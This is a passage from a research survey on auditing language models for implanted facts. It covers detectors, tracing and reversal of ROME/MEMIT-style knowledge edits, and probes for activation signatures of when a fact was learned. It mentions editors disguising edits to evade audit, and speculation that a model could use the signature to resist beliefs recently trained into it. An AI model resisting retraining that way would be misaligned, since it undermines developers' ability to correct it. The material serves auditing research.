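The task became harder when the test facts also came from a different collection. The ROME detectors still scored between 83 and 91%, and the MEMIT detectors between 70 and 77%. For MALMEN, detectors trained on CounterFact and tested on zsRE scored 62 to 64%, but when they were trained on zsRE and tested on CounterFact, F1 fell to 25.9% on GPT-J and 6.8% on GPT2-XL. On a balanced test set, an F1 of 6.8% means the detector caught at most 7% of the edits. The researchers suggest that MALMEN's changes are small and take a different form in each collection, so training a detector on one kind of fact does little to help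 it detect edits to the other.

### What a rank-one edit does to a matrix

An auditor with the weights can also look for the edit there. ROME adds a column times a row to one matrix, and a small example shows what this leaves behind. Suppose that the matrix and the key for the subject's name are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix returns $Wk = (3, 1)$. The editor wants it to return $v_* = (11, -3)$ instead, so the gap is $(8, -4)$. If $C$, the matrix that describes the usual keys, is simply the identity, ROME's update is

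$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk)\,k^T}{k^Tk} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}8\\-4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&4\\-2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

and the edited matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Delta = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix returns $(11, -3)$ for the subject's key, as intended. For the key $(1, -1)$, which is at right angles to the subject's, the edit leaves the output unchanged at $(-1, -1)$.

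Both rows of $\Delta$ are multiples of the subject's key, $(1, 1)$, and both columns are multiples of $(2, -1)$, the direction from the old value to the new one. Anyone who can compute $\Delta$ therefore has a clue to the subject from its rows and a clue to the answer from its columns.

Some of this is visible even without the original matrix $W$, because the edit is large compared with $W$. The largest singular value rises from 2.4 in $W$ to 8.1 in the edited matrix $\hat{W}$, and the input that $\hat{W}$ stretches most lies within four degrees of the subject's key.

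### Reading the new answer and restoring the old one

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025, revised 2026), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues recover the new object from an edited matrix without the original matrix, the prompt or the subject. They first make their own edits and save the edited matrices. They then insert one of these matrices into the model, give the model five meaningless tokens instead of a prompt, and train the remaining weights of one layer until the model outputs that edit's object. After training on 600 matrices, the model can also output the object of an edit it has not seen when that edit's matrix is inserted.

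The method works about as well on relations it wasn't trained on. After training on 20 relations, its accuracy on 11 others ranged from 87% on Qwen2.5 7B to nearly 100% on GPT2-XL. It probably generalizes because ROME makes the new answer so prominent that the model can produce it even without the right question. This excessive prominence probably also shows up as high confidence in the output probabilities.

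Youssef and colleagues reverse an edit by splitting the edited matrix into rank-one components, ordered by singular value, and deleting the largest few. In the small example, deleting the larger component would remove most of the edit, but also half of the matrix. A real matrix has thousands of components, so deleting 15 does little damage. Llama 3 8B did as well on six standard language tasks after the reversal as before it.

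The table gives the results for single ROME edits on CounterFact. The last two columns show the best reversal rate among the settings tried and the number of components deleted to achieve it.

| Model | Released | New object recovered | Original output restored | Components deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 2019 | 99.4% | 94.5% | 11 |
| GPT-J | 2021 | 97.6% | 80.0% | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 96.5% | 80.0% | 15 |
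| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 91.2% | 62.9% | 10 |

In GPT2-XL, the largest component of the edited matrix is almost identical to the update (cosine similarity 0.98), and deleting only that component restores 87% of the outputs. In Llama 3, the update is spread over several components, and deleting only the largest restores 5%.

The reversal rates somewhat overstate how well the method works. The number of components was chosen because it worked best on these particular edits, and an auditor facing an unknown edit can't choose it that way. A reversal also counts as a success as long as the first token matches the original model's. For example, one edit made Qwen2.5 complete "Bruce Fairbairn passed away at" with "London". The repaired model continued with "the age of 8", as the original had, so this counted as a success even though neither model gave a place of death.

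To use either method, an auditor has to know which matrix the edit changed. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, this matrix is easy to identify because more than 80% of the rows of a ROME update point the same way. Adding the update makes the rows of the edited matrix far more similar to one another than the rows in other layers are. In Llama 3, the rows of the update split about evenly between two opposite directions, like the two rows of $\Delta$ in the example, and the similarity hardly changes.

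A more general test is to delete between 0 and 15 of the largest components and count how many different continuations the model gives for the same ordinary text. On 100 Wikipedia passages, GPT-J gave an average of 1.37 different continuations with its original weights and 2.46 with edited ones. Llama 3 gave 1.36 and 1.84. The test could help an auditor find out whether a model has been edited without suspecting a particular fact. To turn this difference in averages into a detector, the auditor would also need to know how much the count varies among unedited models and among models with ordinary fine-tuning.

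Youssef and colleagues also recovered the new object for more than 99% of edits made with another method, MEND, though they tested it only on the two older models. For MEMIT edits, they recovered it 91% of the time on Qwen2.5 and 66% on Mistral 7B. Recovery almost completely failed for AlphaEdit, with an accuracy of 1.9% on GPT2-XL and 2.8% on Llama 3. AlphaEdit is a newer relative of MEMIT that did badly at implanting coherent beliefs in Slocum and colleagues' tests. It projects its update so that it leaves a large sample of existing keys alone, and the new answer ends up much less prominent in the weights.

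AlphaEdit's changes can still be reversed, but only by deleting far more of each edited matrix. On Llama 3, the best setting deleted 2,162 components, more than half of the 4,096 in each matrix, and restored 64% of the original outputs. It is odd that these outputs survive such a large deletion. Some of them are probably generic phrases, like "the age of". Where a real fact came back, it must have come mostly from other parts of the model.

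### Recovering edits from the change in the weights

An auditor who has the weights from before and after an edit can subtract one set from the other to get the update. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the update to identify the subjects of a whole batch of edits. They present this as a privacy attack, because a developer who edits a model to remove someone's personal data might reveal whose data it was, but an auditor could use the same calculation.

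For MEMIT, it goes as follows.

1. Subtract the old matrix from the new one to get $\Delta W$. Its rank is the number of edited facts.
2. Multiply by $C$, which undoes a distortion that the editing formula introduces. The rows of $\Delta W C$ are now combinations of the edited subjects' keys.
3. Compute the singular vectors $V_N$ that span those rows, where $N$ is the number of edits.
4. Run each name on a list of candidates through the old model to get its key $k$, and compute $\rho = \|V_N^T k\| / \|k\|$, the fraction of the key's length that lies in this space.
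5. Pick the $N$ names with the highest scores.

In the small example, $\rho$ is 1 for a name whose key is $(1, 1)$ and 0 for one whose key is $(1, -1)$. The calculation doesn't require the original prompt, because a name's key stays much the same from sentence to sentence.

On GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with batches of 10, 50 or 100 edits, this method identified 93 to 100% of the subjects. Comparing the two models' output probabilities worked almost as well for small batches on GPT-J, but with 100 edits to Llama 3, the comparison found only 43 to 69% of the subjects.

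After finding a subject, Sun and colleagues look for the relation by trying a list of candidate prompts. They rank the prompts by how much the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the model is unsure, has dropped relative to its new level. This again relies on edited models being overconfident. With 100 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the right prompt ranked first about half the time and in the top 20 in at least 94% of cases. On zsRE it ranked first in only 8 to 33% of cases. Some edits contradict what the model has learned so strongly that its uncertainty rises, and the right prompt then ranks near the bottom.

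The calculation works as well on AlphaEdit as on MEMIT, so AlphaEdit leaves a clear trace in the update, even though Youssef and colleagues could recover almost nothing from the edited weights alone. The calculation identifies subjects from a list, while their method generates the new object, but the contrast suggests that having a copy of the old weights can help more than a better detector.

The candidate lists have to include the right subject and prompt. An auditor worried about, say, a few hundred politicians can reasonably assume they do, but one with no particular suspicion has much less reason to. Sun and colleagues also show that an editor can disguise the update so that the analysis points to unrelated subjects, with little loss to the edit's effectiveness. Failing to find an edited subject therefore doesn't rule out an edit.

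### One mask for many edits

The rank-one update depends on the subject and the new answer, so each edit changes the weights differently. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for something that edits of different facts have in common. Their mask is a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry sets the weights to zero where the mask has a zero and leaves the others unchanged.

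They trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits, each with its own edited matrix. Training pushed the model to again prefer the old answer to the new one, while deleting few weights and keeping its predictions close to the original model's. They then tested the mask on 1,700 edits of other facts. They trained a separate mask for MEMIT.

| Model | ROME edits reversed | MEMIT edits reversed |
|---|---|---|
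| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 70% |

These figures measure how often the model gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one, so generic continuations can't inflate them. Without the mask, the edited models gave the old answer the higher probability at most 7% of the time. The masks deleted between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in one layer.

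Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Most edits evidently depend on the weights that the mask deletes. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits need those weights, which is a little too strong because more than a third of the edits still worked.

To see what the mask removes, Holmov and colleagues broke the model's final score for an answer down into contributions from each layer's attention and MLP. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP at the edited layer contributes 4.55 to the new answer, compared with 0.13 for the original fact. Attention in later layers then carries this oversized signal forward. In Llama 3.2, the increase at the edited layer is modest, and most of the extra attention appears in layers 19 to 21. In both models, the later MLPs treat edited and original facts in much the same way. The mask eliminates the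 excess attention and leaves most of the MLP contributions unchanged.

### Suppressed or erased

Holmov and colleagues infer that an edit suppresses the old fact instead of erasing it. The model still contains the information that Marie Curie discovered radium, but a stronger signal for krypton overrides it. The mask is good evidence for this. One grid of zeros and ones can't store the answers for 1,700 facts that weren't in its training data, so those answers must come from the model.

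Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, reached the same conclusion without touching the weights. They trained a prefix of 16 vectors to put in front of a question, using 1,000 edited facts whose old answers they knew. On 1,000 other facts, the prefix made edited models return to their original top prediction 80% of the time, averaged over three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. A version of the prefix made of ordinary text tokens, which works through a normal text interface, managed 49%. (Matching the original model's top prediction is the same generous measure that Youssef and colleagues use.)

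The suppression account also explains why edits often fail to spread to related facts. In Mao and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, ROME edits worked every time on direct questions. On questions that need the edited fact as one step in a chain, the model gave the answer implied by the edit only 21% of the time, up from 16% before editing. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that editing methods succeed through shortcuts, much as adversarial attacks do, without changing what the model understands. All nine methods in its experiments failed completely on one of its two tests.

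If the old fact is still in the model, an auditor could ask about a suspect fact twice, with and without a mask or a prefix, and see whether the answer changes. The auditor would need to know only the editing method, not the real edits, and could train the mask on practice edits in a similar model. But a changed answer would not prove that someone had edited the fact. Baser and colleagues found that their approach also increased the number of facts that unedited models recall correctly, by a relative 54%, so it also recovers some knowledge that a model has trouble retrieving even without an edit.

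This check would miss a claim implanted about a person who did not appear in the model's training data, because the model has no old answer for the edit to suppress.

### Unknown methods and newer models

The biggest weakness of these detectors is that the auditor has to know or guess the editing method. Mao and colleagues trained a classifier like the one in *Has this Fact been Edited?* and detected ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT2-XL with high accuracy. But they concluded that such detectors need separate training for each method and don't generalise well to methods they haven't seen. They give no transfer scores, so it is hard to say how bad the problem is. *Has this Fact been Edited?* also lists dependence on the editing method as a limitation.

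A detector trained on one editing method will probably work less well on others. One trained on ROME relies on extreme confidence, which MALMEN's edits don't produce. MEND raises confidence on untouched facts too, so a cut-off chosen for ROME would presumably cause many false alarms. An auditor could train a detector for each known method and run them all, but five detectors that each flag 5% of untouched facts would together flag up to 25%. They might also miss edits made with a sixth method.

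If all edits suppress the old fact through the same mask, a detector based on that suppression might transfer where one based on confidence does not. Holmov and colleagues suggest that this common mechanism is why classifiers can recognise edits at all. But their evidence covers only ROME and MEMIT, which share most of their mathematics. They did not test MEND or MALMEN, the methods whose edits are hardest to detect.

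The models are also old and, by current standards, very small. The main detection results come from GPT2-XL and GPT-J, released in 2019 and 2021. Baser and colleagues' experiments, from November 2026, use both along with Llama 3 8B. None of the detection, tracing or reversal experiments used a model released after 2024 or one with more than 8 billion weights.

High confidence in edited facts may be a weaker signal in newer models. Holmov and colleagues compared the probability that the original model gives to an original fact with the probability that an edited model gives to an edited one. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the average from 0.045 to 0.87, a gap of 3.8 standard deviations. In Llama 3.2 the gap was only 0.34 standard deviations. If both sets of probabilities followed bell curves, a random edited fact would have a higher probability than a random original one more than 99% of the time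 in GPT-2 XL, but only about 60% of the time in Llama 3.2. The Llama probabilities are strangely low for successful edits (0.0002 on average), so part of the difference may come from how the researchers scored the answers. A detector that relies on confidence would need testing on a recent model before an auditor could trust it there.

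## Evidence that activations show when something was learned

Detectors for knowledge editing depend on side effects of particular methods, such as the extreme confidence that ROME produces. But all facts implanted in a finished model were learned late, whatever the method. If activations depend on when a model learned something, an auditor could look for facts learned late without knowing how they were inserted.

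An acquisition-time signature is a property of activations that differs between material the model was trained on earlier and later, even when the content, wording and amount of training are similar. Suppose a researcher randomly splits similar facts into sets $D_1, \dots, D_6$ and trains a model on them in that order. A number $s(h)$ computed from the activation $h$ is an acquisition-time signature if it tends to be higher (or lower) for facts from later sets.

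The condition about similar material matters because activations also carry information about when events happened. According to the Alignment Forum post *calendar feature geometry in gpt 2 layer 8 residual stream*, linear probes can predict the year of an event from a model's activations. If a developer trains a model further on last year's news, a probe that seems to detect what the model learned late might just be detecting which events are recent.

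### A known order and invented names

Most released models are poorly suited to testing whether activations show when something was learned. Few developers publish the order of their training data, and famous names appear throughout it. Cleopatra's name appeared many times in the pretraining data of Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about 1 billion weights, so the model did not learn about her at a single moment.

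Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) avoided this problem in *Language models' activations linearly encode training-order recency* by teaching the model about thousands of invented names in an order they controlled.

1. Take about 16,000 historical figures from a database and replace each name with an alias, a random string of five characters. If Cleopatra becomes "xyzab", she is "xyzab" in every example.
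2. Write short questions and answers about each figure's gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality, and use four of the six for training.
3. Split the figures into six sets of about 2,600, with no figure in more than one set. Fine-tune the model on the first set, then on the second, and so on up to the sixth.
4. Ask the finished model a kind of question that did not occur in training, such as "What does xyzab mean?" or "Who is xyzab?", without supplying an answer.
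5. Record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and average them over the test names from each set.

The aliases are random strings, so a question about an early name looks no different from one about a late name. All the aliases have the same number of tokens, so the activations being compared come from the same position in each question. The answers can't indicate the stage either, because the test questions don't contain them.

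### Computing a time axis

A two-dimensional example shows how to turn stage averages into a time axis. Suppose the average activation is $c_1 = (2, 3)$ for names from the first stage and $c_6 = (5, 7)$ for names from the last. The axis is the difference between them, $a = c_6 - c_1 = (3, 4)$. The position of any activation along it is

$$s(h) = \frac{(h - c_1)\cdot a}{a \cdot a}$$

This position is 0 at the first average and 1 at the last. If the names from the third stage average $(4, 4)$, their position is $(2 \times 3 + 1 \times 4)/25 = 0.4$.

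Now suppose that each of the two outer stages contains just two names.

| Stage | Activation | Position on the axis |
|---|---|---|
| First | (−1, 2) | −0.52 |
| First | (5, 4) | 0.52 |
| Last | (3, 5) | 0.44 |
| Last | (7, 9) | 1.56 |

The averages are still 0 and 1, but one of the early names now has a higher value than one of the late names. A classifier with a cut-off at 0.5 would misclassify both.

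### The order of the stage averages

In the real model, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the six averages fell along the axis in the exact order of training. They ran the procedure four times independently, with new random aliases each time, and got the same order in every run.

An axis drawn from the first stage's average to the last stage's will always put those two stages in the right order, but it doesn't determine the order of the four stages in between. Those would fall in the right order by chance in only one run in 24, and in all of four independent runs about once in 330,000 attempts.

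They also computed the axis from other pairs of stages. An axis computed from only the fifth and sixth averages still put all six stages in order, as did one from the third and fifth. Axes based on two early stages, such as the first and second, did a little worse and swapped a few neighbouring stages in several runs. Even so, the direction in which the sixth stage differs from the fifth also distinguishes the second from the first, as one would expect if a single property changes gradually with training time.

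The six averages lie on a straight line only in a suitably chosen two-dimensional projection. The direction along which they differ most accounts for 72% of the variation among them, and the next direction accounts for 10%. They form a slight curve when plotted along those two directions.

The lines from the four runs were also roughly parallel. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the direction was probably there before fine-tuning began, because all four runs started from the same pre-trained model. This is plausible, but the runs also used the same training procedure and the same kind of data, either of which might push the activations in a similar direction. Whatever the cause, the parallel lines suggest that an auditor could find the axis by training one copy of the model on practice names and then use it on another copy, at least if the two have a similar history.

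### Telling individual names apart

An auditor can't use averages to tell when a model learned a particular fact, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes on names from the first and last training stages and tested them on other names from those stages. The probes were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In an online summary, *Fresh in memory* (2025), Krasheninnikov gives the best accuracy as 95% and says that stages close together in training are harder to distinguish than stages far apart.

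A rough calculation shows why neighbouring stages are hard to tell apart. Suppose that positions along the axis follow a bell curve of the same width in every stage. An accuracy of 90% in separating the first and last stages then means that their averages are about 2.6 standard deviations apart. If the six stages are evenly spaced, neighbouring averages are only about 0.5 standard deviations apart, and the best cut-off on this axis would sort names from two neighbouring stages correctly about 60% of the time. A probe trained on just those two stages might do better, because it could also use other directions. The averages are still easy to put in order, because averaging over, say, 500 names makes the random variation about 22 times smaller.

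The signature also makes up little of the activations' total variance, with the two directions that best separate the six averages holding about 1%. In a two-stage version of the experiment, early and late names overlapped completely along the two directions of greatest variance. A method that looks for the direction of greatest variance, like that of Tran and colleagues, would therefore miss the signature. A probe can find it only because researchers train it on names whose stages they know.

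### Checks and variations

A probe could reach 90% accuracy for reasons unrelated to training order. The sets might happen to contain different kinds of people or aliases, or the probe might be overfitting. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran three checks, and accuracy fell to 50% in each.

- They trained the model on all six sets mixed together from the start. The names and facts were the same, but no set came earlier than another.
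- They took the activations from the model before any fine-tuning. If the aliases in one set simply looked different from those in another, a probe should have been able to tell them apart here too.
- They shuffled the labels used to train the probe, which would have exposed a mistake in the testing procedure.

The random aliases are unlike anything in normal text, so the researchers also built a more natural dataset. Its aliases were made-up phrases of one or two ordinary adjectives and a noun, and its questions and statements came in more than 17,000 variants instead of a handful. Probe accuracy fell to about 80%. One possible reason is that ordinary words already mean something to the model, which makes the activations vary more from name to name, but the paper doesn't isolate the cause. An implanted fact in a normal document is more like this dataset than the one with random strings,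 so 80% is probably the more relevant figure.

The signature also appeared in several models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and when the model went through each stage's data only once. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. In a model with 8 billion weights fine-tuned this way, probes were right about 85% of the time. The signature therefore doesn't require changing every weight, which matters because many people use low-rank fine-tuning on open models to reduce memory use substantially.

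Comparing the probes gave further evidence of a common direction. The researchers trained a probe for each of the 15 possible pairs of the six stages. The probe for the first and last stages was the most similar in direction to all the others. Probes from separate runs, with different aliases and different test questions, also pointed in related directions. This similarity disappeared when the labels in one of the runs were random.

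Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2026) presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as *Fresh in Memory*, with the same main numbers as in 2025. No independent group seems to have published a replication by early December 2026. The variations above suggest that the result doesn't depend on the choice of model or training method, but they all come from one group working with two versions of one dataset.

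### Asking the model for the stage

A probe may detect a property in the activations that the model's own computations don't use. To test whether the model could use the signature, Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model that had gone through two stages and fine-tuned it again to say which stage an alias came from, answering "A" for the first and "B" for the second. The model was right 79.8% of the time on aliases left out of this extra training.

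The model must have learned to use something that differs between early and late names, since it couldn't have memorised the answers for names left out of training. But the experiment doesn't show that a model can report when it learned a fact without being trained to, or that it uses this information when answering ordinary questions. Krasheninnikov speculates that a model could in principle use the signature to recognise beliefs recently trained into it and resist them. To do that, the model would have to learn by itself a skill that the researchers had to teach with labelled examples.

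The method also doesn't save an auditor much work. It requires names with known stages, as a probe does, plus permission to fine-tune the model. An auditor with that much access could probably get a better answer from a probe.

### The distance from an implanted fact

All these results come from models with at most 8 billion weights, and the researchers knew the training order only within fine-tuning. In the main experiment, each alias also appeared in only one training stage before the test, whereas an implanted fact is usually about something that was already in the pre-training data. For example, if a model is trained on the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F, only the temperature is new, and not cakes or ovens.

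Krasheninnikov and colleagues came closest to this case when they used every alias in two stages, with different questions in each. For example, a figure's birth date might appear in the first stage and their occupation in the second. Probes could identify the stage in which a question had appeared only about 60% of the time. This suggests that the signature is tied mainly to the name, and that a fact learned late is much harder to recognise if the model had already learned about its subject than if the subject was also new.

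The training schedule was also unusual because the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, stayed constant throughout. In large training runs it normally falls towards the end, and there is some evidence that this decline makes early and late material harder to tell apart.

### Training order in pre-training

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest using the axis found during fine-tuning to study the order of the pre-training data, but nobody appears to have tried this. Other researchers have tested for pre-training order using a model's output probabilities. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted a way for a developer to prove that someone else's model derives from its own. (A palimpsest is a reused parchment that still shows traces of older writing.) The developer measures the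 probability that the suspect model gives each of a set of passages from the developer's training data, then checks whether passages from later in training tend to have higher probabilities. If the developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model should show no such correlation.

The correlation exists in the open model families Pythia and OLMo, but is usually between 0.001 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, the later of two random passages would have the higher probability only about 53% of the time. The test works because it uses many passages, up to a million, each 64 tokens long. With a correlation of 0.01, reaching $p = 10^{-8}$ takes roughly 300,000 passages.

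With enough passages, a test can detect traces of the order of training even after much further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues found traces of the order of OLMo's first pass through its data after the model had trained on another 544 billion tokens. They also found strong evidence from these traces of order that the developers of one widely used Pythia model trained it on the version of the data with duplicates ($p = 10^{-60}$), although its documentation states that they used the version without them. Such a test can answer a question about a whole training run, but it gives almost no information about any single passage.

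Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, studied timing more directly. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, inserting thousands of new documents at known points, and compared the result with the original run, which used the same data in the same order without those documents. Training on documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates initially raised the probability the model assigned to them, but at most 21% of the peak effect remained at the end. The final effect depended only weakly on when a document had appeared.

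The falling learning rate explains how both can be true. It fell steadily to zero in this run, so an early document changed the model more than a late one, but its effect had more time to fade. Suppose training on an early document raises its score by five units and four of them fade, while training on a late document raises its score by one unit and none of it fades. Both scores end up one unit higher, so the two documents can't be distinguished by their final scores.

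Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026) also found that how well a finished model retains a batch of training data depends on when the batch appeared in training, and that they can predict this effect from the optimiser settings. A method that relies on how well the model retains a text would therefore have to account for the training schedule. It isn't clear whether a probe on activations would have the same problem, because nobody has tried the six-stage experiment with a falling learning rate.

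### Why order changes the weights

Training on the same two datasets in a different order generally gives different weights, and the reason is simple to derive. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients for datasets $A$ and $B$ at the starting weights $\theta_0$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. One step on $A$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$. By then the gradient for $B$ has changed to about $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$, where the matrix $H_B$ describes how $B$'s gradient changes as the weights move. After a step on each, the weights are approximately

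$$\theta_{AB} = \theta_0 - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_B g_A$$

Swapping $A$ and $B$ changes only the last term, so the two orders differ by

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 (H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$$

*Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) used this to tell which of two models had trained on which dataset first. The test checks whether the actual difference between the two models' weights points along the predicted direction or against it. It was right in 66 of 72 cases across four language models. Sweeney calls the activation probe of Krasheninnikov and colleagues the closest earlier work, though the two methods measure different things.

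An auditor could rarely use this test, because it needs both datasets and two copies of the model trained in opposite orders. With only one of the two copies, accuracy was 78% on one of the four models and no better than chance on the others. The difference also fades quickly. In runs where it was clear at first, a median of 27% remained after four more training steps on other data, and 7% after sixteen. The activation signature lasted much longer, and probes could still detect it after 30 more epochs of training on data from all the stages mixed together.

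## What the acquisition-time signature measures

Each stage of the six-stage experiment happened only once, so the names the model was trained on first had also gone longest without appearing in training, and were probably the ones it recalled least well. The signature could reflect any of these properties, and an auditor needs to know which.

- Time since first exposure: how long ago the model first trained on a name.
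- Time since last exposure: how long ago it last did so.
- Amount of training: how many times it trained on the name altogether.
- Familiarity: whether it recognises the name.
- Confidence: how sure it is about what comes next in a text that mentions the name.

The amount of training can't explain the order by itself, because every stage lasted five epochs, or passes through its data. Recognition alone can't explain it either, because the model had trained on all six sets of names. Both could still contribute, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran further experiments to separate these properties.

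### Teaching an old stage again

After a model had gone through all six stages, a seventh stage trained it again on one of the six sets. The average for that set moved past all the others to the recent end of the axis. If the axis measured time since first exposure, the average should have stayed roughly where it was.

The result is also evidence against the signature measuring the average time of all exposures, a possibility Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider elsewhere. Suppose the model repeats the second stage for five epochs, the same length as the other stages. It then trains on those names during epochs 5 to 10 and 30 to 35, so their average exposure is at epoch 20. That is earlier than the average for the fifth stage (22.5) or the sixth (27.5), yet a repeated set ended up beyond both.

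Time since last exposure correctly predicts the move, but so does the amount of training, because the repeated set has now had twice as much training as the other sets.

Repeating a stage sometimes also moved the stages that had followed it along with it, and they came out in reverse order. The repetition didn't change when or how often the model trained on those later stages relative to one another, so a signature that measured either should not have reversed them. Nobody seems to have explained the reversal.

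### Extra training and names never seen

When one stage lasted 15 epochs instead of five, its average moved further towards the recent end, and the gap between it and the stage before widened. This suggests that the amount of training matters, but the evidence is weakened by the fact that the earlier stage was then 15 epochs in the past instead of five, and the longer time since last exposure could also explain the wider gap. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a large enough imbalance, such as 30 epochs followed by a stage of three, would put two stages in the wrong order, but they didn't test this.

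They also followed all six sets of names through training, including sets the model hadn't been trained on yet. Names it had never seen lay at the opposite end of the recency axis from the newest ones. From the fourth stage onwards, the first-stage names had moved so close to the never-seen names that this axis no longer distinguished them. The model hadn't forgotten the first-stage names, since a different axis, drawn from never-seen names to first-stage names, still separated the two groups. A position at the old end of the recency axis can therefore mean either "learned long ago" or "never learned".

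All this resembles a fading memory. In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, Potts (2026) collects evidence that a model's memory of a text jumps when it trains on the text and then declines. In one test on OLMo 2 7B, the loss on a newly inserted text (lower means better prediction) fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 training steps. It then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55, still well below its starting value.

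Fading could explain several features of the measured averages, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose each stage leaves a memory of strength 1, and each later stage halves it. After six stages the strengths, from first stage to last, are 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. They follow the order of training, the recent stages are further apart than the old ones, and the first stage is close to zero, the strength for a name never seen. The measured averages have all three properties. Repeating a stage or training on it for longer would also move it towards the recent end, as happened in the experiments.

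If the signature does measure the strength of a memory, it won't always track when the model acquired that memory. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tried a schedule that cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The finished model did best on data it had seen before the cut, rather than on the data it saw last.

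### Thirty epochs of mixed data

The fading account is hard to reconcile with the results of training on mixed data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model that had been through the six stages for another 30 epochs on all six sets shuffled together. By the end, the model had seen every set equally recently and equally often.

The averages moved closer together but stayed in their original order. Probe accuracy in separating first-stage from last-stage names fell from over 90% to about 63% for the random strings, and from about 80% to about 60% for the more natural aliases. Most of the drop came in the first few epochs, and then accuracy levelled off. The researchers trained new probes at each checkpoint, so the probes could detect the remaining signal even if its direction had shifted.

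If the signature measured either time since last exposure or amount of training, the result here should be 50%. Fading memory doesn't explain the result any better. Thirty epochs on six sets take as long as 36 of the original stages, so in the toy calculation the difference between the first and last sets would shrink by a factor of about 69 billion. With slower fading, more of the difference would remain, but it should keep shrinking instead of levelling off.

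| Reading | Six equal stages in order | Repeated stage becomes the latest | Extra epochs push a stage further | Order survives mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time since first exposure | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits |
| Time since last exposure | Fits | Fits | Fits in part | Conflicts |
| Amount of training | Conflicts | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| Plain recognition | Conflicts | Conflicts | Conflicts | Conflicts |
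| Strength of a fading memory | Fits | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |

The axis probably reflects mostly how recently and how heavily the model trained on a name, plus a remnant of the original order that further training doesn't remove. No simpler reading fits all four results. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the remnant persists because it doesn't interfere with training. Output probabilities also retain traces of training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained small models for up to ten passes through a set of short stories, with a new random order each time. The finished models' probabilities still correlated with the order of many, but not all, of the earlier passes.

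The remaining signal is tied to names, but an auditor cares about facts. The signal for individual questions was much weaker, with probes reaching only about 60% accuracy when every name appeared in both stages, and it disappeared completely after mixed training.

### Matching early and late names on 13 statistics

Confidence is a possible confound that needs a different kind of test. If the model makes more confident predictions after names it learned late in training, or if those names produce longer activation vectors, a probe could separate them from earlier names without detecting when they were learned.

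To check this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured 13 statistics for each name in a model with two training stages. Six describe the activation vector: its length, its largest component, and the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of its components. The other seven, which include the largest logit and the entropy, describe the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities. They divided the range of each statistic into bins and discarded probe-training examples until each bin, or combination of bins, held as many early names as late ones. From a bin with 30 early and 50 late names, they would keep 30 of each. A probe trained on the remaining names can't learn, for example, to label a name as late because its activation vector is long.

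Balancing discards examples, which lowers accuracy by itself, so they compared each balanced probe with one trained on a random sample of the same size. Balancing the six activation statistics made little difference beyond the loss of data, except at two of the last ten token positions. Balancing the seven output statistics affected the same two positions somewhat more strongly. They also had the model write 20 short continuations from each position and balanced the examples on how uncertain and varied these were. At most positions, this lowered accuracy by a few percentage points.

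At the last token, activation vectors for late names were about 4.5% longer on average. If the lengths are normally distributed, a classifier using length alone would be right about 62% of the time. At another position, the average lengths were the same for both groups, but probes still reached about 70% accuracy.

The test makes it unlikely that a probe succeeds just by using the length of the vector or the model's certainty about the next token. It can't rule out properties that the 13 statistics don't capture. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have the same length, largest component, mean and standard deviation, but a linear probe can separate them. Familiarity could also be a direction that these statistics don't capture.

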